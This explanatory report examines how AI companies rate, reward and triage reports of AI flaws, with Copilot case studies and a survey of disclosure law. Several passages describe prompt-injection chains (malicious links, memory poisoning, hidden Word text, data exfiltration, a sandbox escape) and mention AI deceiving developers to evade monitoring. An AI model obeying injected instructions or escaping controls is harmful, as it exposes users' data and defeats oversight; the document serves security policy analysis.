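Microsoft's security staff use a public table as a guide when someone reports a flaw in one of its AI products. For prompt injection, the rating depends on what the attacker gains and how much the victim has to do. Microsoft rates an attack as "critical" if it can steal another user's data, or act with that user's privileges, without any action by the victim. If the victim has to click something, the rating drops one step to "important". The staff also consider how easy the attack is, but nothing in the table depends on how strangely the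 model behaves.

When an attacker extracts information from a model, the severity rating depends on how sensitive the information is. Reconstructing a record from the training data rates "important" if the data was confidential and "low" if it was public. The attacker must also be able to tell with enough confidence that the information is real for the leak to get a rating. Under these rules, ChatGPT's odd replies to repeated words in 2023 would have had no rating while everyone took them for nonsense. Even after researchers matched the replies to training data, much of the leak might have rated "low" because the text was already on the public web.

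Microsoft does not treat extracting a system prompt as a vulnerability. It also gives no severity rating to content problems, such as hate speech or help with making weapons. It only decides whether each one is in scope for investigation, based partly on how detailed the answer is and whether the information is available elsewhere. Most under-refusals are content problems, so Microsoft does not rate them on its scale from low to critical, and a mild one cannot count as a low-severity version of something worse. Microsoft still welcomes reports of them because they help it set its standards.

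Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* pays between $250 and $30,000 for flaws rated moderate or higher, and nothing for those rated low. It normally excludes leaked system prompts, prompt injections that affect only the person who wrote them, and cases where the model only appears to run code. It also usually pays nothing for types of flaws that Microsoft is already trying to fix more broadly.

Microsoft is more suspicious of small failures in Windows. If outsiders can reach a piece of code and make it write to memory it should not touch, Microsoft rates the flaw as at least "important", even without a working exploit. A flaw that only lets a web page crash the Edge browser is rated "low". The rules for Windows servers also cover a fault much like ChatGPT's in March 2023, in which a user receives a random stranger's session. Microsoft rates it "moderate", lower than a fault that lets an attacker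 choose the victim.

The Windows rules also cover vulnerabilities combined with features that work as designed. If the combination lets an attacker do something worse, Microsoft rates the vulnerability by that worse result. The AI table has no such rule, although an assistant's ordinary features are especially useful to attackers. Copilot can read email, fetch web pages and remember instructions. A prompt injection that affects only its author becomes dangerous when one of these features can deliver it to someone else.

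Microsoft's staff can still consider how flaws combine, even without a written rule. CPO Magazine's *“SearchLeak” Copilot Vulnerability Chain Turns the AI Assistant Into a Data Theft* describes three flaws in Copilot that were not very worrying separately. Microsoft rated the chain of three as critical, but only after researchers had put it together.

### What Google, OpenAI and Anthropic pay for

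Before October 2025, Google handled AI reports under its rules for product abuse. These *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* based rewards on the probability and impact of an attack, with a maximum of $13,337. Unlike the nuclear regulator, Google estimated the probability of the reported attack, not the chance that the same weakness would lead to a worse one. The rules excluded unexpected output reported without a convincing attack scenario. Even a backdoor qualified only if the model's output changed a victim's account or data.

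Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025) announced a separate Google reward programme for AI in *How we're securing the AI frontier*. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, the top reward is for reporting attacks that change a victim's account or data in one of Google's main products. Reports of sensitive data theft can earn $15,000. Prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment problems are out of scope on their own, though an injection that causes one of the listed harms would presumably qualify. Google said a reward programme was not the right format for content problems and asked people to report them inside the product.

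OpenAI launched a Safety Bug Bounty in March 2026 for risks that may not count as security vulnerabilities (OpenAI, 2026). It covers attacks that hijack a user's AI agent, leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information and ways around account restrictions. Jailbreaks are out of scope, although OpenAI sometimes runs private contests on particular dangers, such as biological weapons. OpenAI may also pay for reports of other flaws if they create a direct path to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". A mild anomaly usually does not qualify, because nobody has yet shown how it could lead to harm.

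The programme also has a reproducibility threshold, which applies only to attacks in which an outsider's text hijacks a user's agent. These attacks must work at least 50% of the time. The threshold makes reports quick to check, but it measures how reliably an attack works on one victim, and an attacker may target thousands. An attack that works one time in 20 would fall below the threshold, but if 10,000 people's agents each read the attacker's text once, it would hijack about 500 of them. Even against a single victim, the same attack would have a better than even chance of working at least once in 14 independent attempts.

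The announcement does not set a number of trials, and that number also affects who passes. In ten trials, an attack with a true success rate of 30% has a 15% chance of working at least five times. An attack with a true rate of 50% has a 38% chance of working fewer than five times.

Anthropic is an exception in offering rewards for jailbreaks. In August 2024 it offered up to $15,000 for *universal* jailbreaks, which get a model to answer a wide range of forbidden questions. In May 2025 it offered up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks that could get past its classifiers for weapons-related requests. In an earlier test of such classifiers, a jailbreak counted as universal only if it produced detailed answers to all ten questions on a list, and none of the 183 participants found one.

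These contests reward findings that are closer to precursors of exploitable failures than those the other programmes reward. A method that works on many questions probably exposes a weakness in the safeguard, even if no attacker has used it, whereas a single forbidden answer may be due to chance. But requiring such a method would exclude most of the lapses that ordinary users see.

### The policies of 264 companies

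Most companies say much less about AI flaws than these four. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) looked for the reporting policies of 264 companies with substantial AI products. They found no reporting channel at 96 (36%), and only 48 (18%) had a policy that mentioned AI flaws.

The study then counted how often those 48 policies accepted or excluded each type of flaw. Each row of the table includes only the policies that mention that type.

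| Type of flaw | In scope | Out of scope | Share in scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaches of system security, such as access to others' data | 29 | 3 | 91% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 | 14% |

The 27% figure for jailbreaks comes from only 11 mentions, and the three companies that accept them are about 1% of the full sample. The study's introduction gives 17% for hallucinations, but one in seven is 14%. With numbers this small, one company changing its policy could shift either percentage noticeably.

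Companies usually accept a report that identifies a broken security rule and often exclude one that describes only what the model wrote, though the exact figures are less clear than this pattern. Policies that do not mention AI are harder to interpret. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, has such a policy but has fixed prompt injection flaws.

Piao and colleagues also compared the policies with about 320 public incidents involving these companies. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation accounted for 41% of the incidents, but only 5% of the companies accepted reports of such problems. The incidents come largely from news coverage, which probably favours misinformation, so the real gap may be smaller. The policy data end in August 2025, before Google and OpenAI started their new programmes, but both exclude jailbreaks too.

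### Why companies turn mild failures away

The most common reason in the policies was a lack of demonstrated impact, cited by eight companies. Seven described the behaviour as expected, five cited a failure to reproduce the problem, four accepted the risk as low, and two said they could not patch the flaw.

OpenAI, one of those two, described model security problems in its policy as "not standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly". Google thought that fully preventing jailbreaks might be infeasible. These problems are hard to fix because retraining a model to refuse one request may change its answers to many others.

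Even after a company accepts a report of a flaw, it may struggle to fix it. *Microsoft Copilot’s ‘Word worm’ still works 144 days after disclosure* (Constantin, 2026) describes hidden text in a Word document that makes Copilot alter a report and copy the same text into the finished file. Microsoft made two fixes, but neither removed the underlying flaw. This supports the companies' claim that such flaws have no simple fix, but that is a poor reason to ignore them, since this one could change the figures in someone's report without their noticing.

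Companies also have to limit the number of reports they read. ThaiCERT's *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Strategy, Raises Android Rewards to $1.5 Million* (2026) reports that AI tools had caused a surge of submissions to Google's Android and Chrome programmes, many of them poor in quality or describing flaws with no realistic way to exploit them. Google changed its rewards to favour quality and real-world impact. This change did not cover its AI programme. However, odd chatbot replies are much easier to find than browser bugs, so a reward for them would probably attract even more reports.

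Trends also arguably matter more than single reports. Because a model draws its words at random, one bad answer reveals little, but a sudden rise in bad answers suggests that something has changed. Google asks for the model and the context with each content report, so it could count failures by kind. Piao and colleagues recommend that companies at least track content problems, even if bounty programmes don't cover them, and share enough data for outsiders to study where the threshold should be.

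Tracking trends in reports works well for finding common failures but not rare ones. A flaw that produces three strange replies a month may be serious and still never show up in a chart. Even common failures can take time to notice, as Anthropic found with its three bugs in August 2025.

### Testing the critics' case on Copilot

Critics reply that companies lose early warnings when they close reports of mild failures. HackingPassion's *Microsoft Patches Copilot Vulnerability That Leaked Data with One Click* (2026), a post on a personal blog, claims that Microsoft dismissed researchers' reports and was then proved wrong. Its main example is John Russell, a cybersecurity engineer who reported four problems in Copilot.

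As TecnetOne describes them, two were prompt injections that revealed Copilot's system prompt. Another got a forbidden type of file past the upload filter by disguising it as text. In the last, Russell ran commands inside the *sandbox*, the isolated environment where Copilot executes code. Microsoft closed the reports because the issues affected only the user's own session and gave no access to anyone else's data. Russell made the dispute public in January 2026. He pointed out that Anthropic's Claude had refused the same inputs, so the problem could not simply be a limit of all language models.

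That is good evidence that Microsoft could have done something, but it does not show that the behaviour was dangerous, since Claude may just have been stricter. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, takes a middle position on system prompts. It considers a leak important if the prompt contains secrets or if the company relies on the prompt to enforce security rules.

A week after Russell's disclosure, Microsoft patched a flaw that was plainly dangerous. Taler (2026) explains in *Reprompt* that a link to Copilot's real website could carry an attacker's instructions, which Copilot followed in the victim's logged-in session. Copilot's protection against data leaks covered only the first web request in a series, so later requests could send personal information to the attacker. The flaw affected the personal version of Copilot but not the business version. The security firm Varonis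 had reported it five months before the patch, according to Windows Central (2026).

Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) describes a second attack on the personal version of Copilot, built from three flaws. A link could again make Copilot run an attacker's instructions, Copilot could send data from connected email and file services to an outside server, and a web page could plant lasting instructions in Copilot's memory. Varonis had seen no sign that attackers had used CoSnitch.

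| Report | Microsoft received it | Outcome | Who was affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reprompt | August 2025 | Patched in January 2026 | Anyone who clicked a link |
| CoSnitch | December 2025 | Patched in August 2026 | Anyone who clicked a link |
| Russell's four problems | By January 2026 | Closed as not vulnerabilities | Only the user's own session |

The dates are evidence against the simplest version of the critics' account. Microsoft already had both of Varonis's reports when Russell went public, so it did not need his findings to learn about either flaw.

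Russell's problems also shared no specific cause with the other two. Hiding the system prompt and tightening the upload filter would not have stopped a link from running an attacker's instructions or extended the leak protection to later requests. His injections did share a very general weakness with CoSnitch. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* traces the memory flaw to AI systems' inability to tell instructions from data. But that weakness was already well known, and it does not indicate which feature an attacker will use next. The upload and sandbox problems seem to have had nothing in common with Reprompt and CoSnitch except the product.

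A later sandbox flaw looks like a closer match. Knight (2026), in *AI sandbox escape uncovered in Microsoft Copilot flaw*, reports that researchers at Rubrik Zero Labs used a Word document to break out of Copilot's sandbox into Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Running commands inside a sandbox may well be a step towards escaping it, but a sandbox is meant to contain such commands. An escape needs a separate flaw in the isolation, and Russell did not report one.

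Copilot has had so many serious flaws that almost any closed report about it will soon look like a missed warning. On 5 December 2026, Fadilpašić (2026), in *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot*, reported three more similar attacks, together named ReLeak. A critic who claims that Microsoft missed a warning therefore has to show that the reported behaviour and the later flaw had a common cause, because their order proves very little.

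Reprompt and CoSnitch both depended on links that could submit instructions in someone else's session. Varonis notes that SearchLeak, another Copilot flaw it discovered, also needed only one click on a legitimate-looking link. The January patch for Reprompt apparently left CoSnitch's route open, since Microsoft did not patch CoSnitch until August. The useful early sign was a known vulnerability rather than an odd reply, as with the image leaks that came before EchoLeak.

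The same kind of link also has a milder use. Microsoft found many real attempts to plant product recommendations in the memory of AI assistants, for example through a button that offers to summarise a web page. The victim might notice only that the assistant keeps praising one supplier. An engineer who traced this to its source would find a link that sent the assistant instructions as if they came from the user, which is also how Reprompt began. This is a much better example of a mild failure worth investigating than anything in Russell's reports.

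The way Varonis found CoSnitch also gives the critics some support. Its researchers asked Copilot why a link could not run a prompt automatically. Copilot replied that this was impossible, but its explanation included an undocumented setting and the protections that had supposedly disabled it. The researchers tried the setting and it worked. This disclosure was similar to leaking a system prompt, which Microsoft does not count as a vulnerability, but it led directly to an exploit.

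The researchers kept asking until they got something useful, so this was not an anomaly that an ordinary user found by chance. Models also invent technical details, and most claims like this one may be false. But Microsoft's engineers can check a claim about their own software against the code, which should take far less time than investigating a vague complaint about strange behaviour.

Microsoft's Windows rule on combinations suggests a better way to triage Russell's injections. Strictly, the rule applies only after Microsoft has accepted something as a vulnerability, but the same reasoning would lead an engineer to look for any normal feature that could carry an injection from the attacker's session into someone else's. In Copilot, links that fill in a prompt were such a feature. Repeating the injection alone, however often, would not have revealed this.

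### Proposals for AI flaw reports

Some researchers want companies to collect reports of a wider range of problems without calling each one a vulnerability. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) argues for a process designed for AI systems, whose problems often fall outside the usual definition of a security flaw. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes standard reports for AI flaws, legal protection for people who look for them in good faith, and a centre that would pass each report to every company the flaw may affect.

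Companies' handling of reports matters beyond their own products because many products run on another company's model. Someone who finds a flaw in a shop's chatbot may not know which company made the model, and the shop may be unable to fix the flaw. Piao and colleagues recommend that businesses using another company's model either forward reports to its developer or tell people which developer to contact. A shared record of reports could also show that the same oddity had appeared in several products, which no single company would see.

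*To Err is AI* (McGregor et al., 2024) describes a trial at a hacking conference in August 2024, where 495 participants tested OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. A panel paid those who showed that the public needed to know more about the model's purpose, abilities or dangers, and decided what to change in the documentation. Changing the documentation partly answers the objection that model flaws have no discrete fix, because a developer can correct a misleading description in a day even if retraining takes months.

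A standard report could also preserve failures below OpenAI's 50% threshold if it recorded the number of attempts as well as failures. Ten reports that each found the same harmful answer once in 100 tries would then give a rough estimate of its elicitation probability. The main drawback is that better forms do not reduce the number of reports, so a company would still need a way to choose which ones to investigate.

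### Whether the law covers near misses

Laws on AI incidents mostly require a report only after serious harm. The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident as one that directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of legal duties that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

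Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. Providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, will have a similar duty once that part of the AI Act applies. Neither duty covers near misses, because they lead to none of the outcomes that define a serious incident. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models mentions near misses only as supporting information for a serious incident report, which should include any patterns that may be connected to the incident, such as data on earlier near misses.

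California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which the governor signed in September 2025, goes slightly further. It gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Three of the four kinds of incident involve actual harm. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Developers must report this even if nobody was hurt. Such deception is a precursor in the full sense, but it is far more alarming than gibberish, a broken data file or a single forbidden answer.

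Privacy and security laws can apply to smaller failures. Under the EU's general data protection law, a company must report a leak of personal data within 72 hours unless the leak is unlikely to put people at risk. A company that showed users the titles of strangers' chats could have to report it. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting and lets them report near misses.
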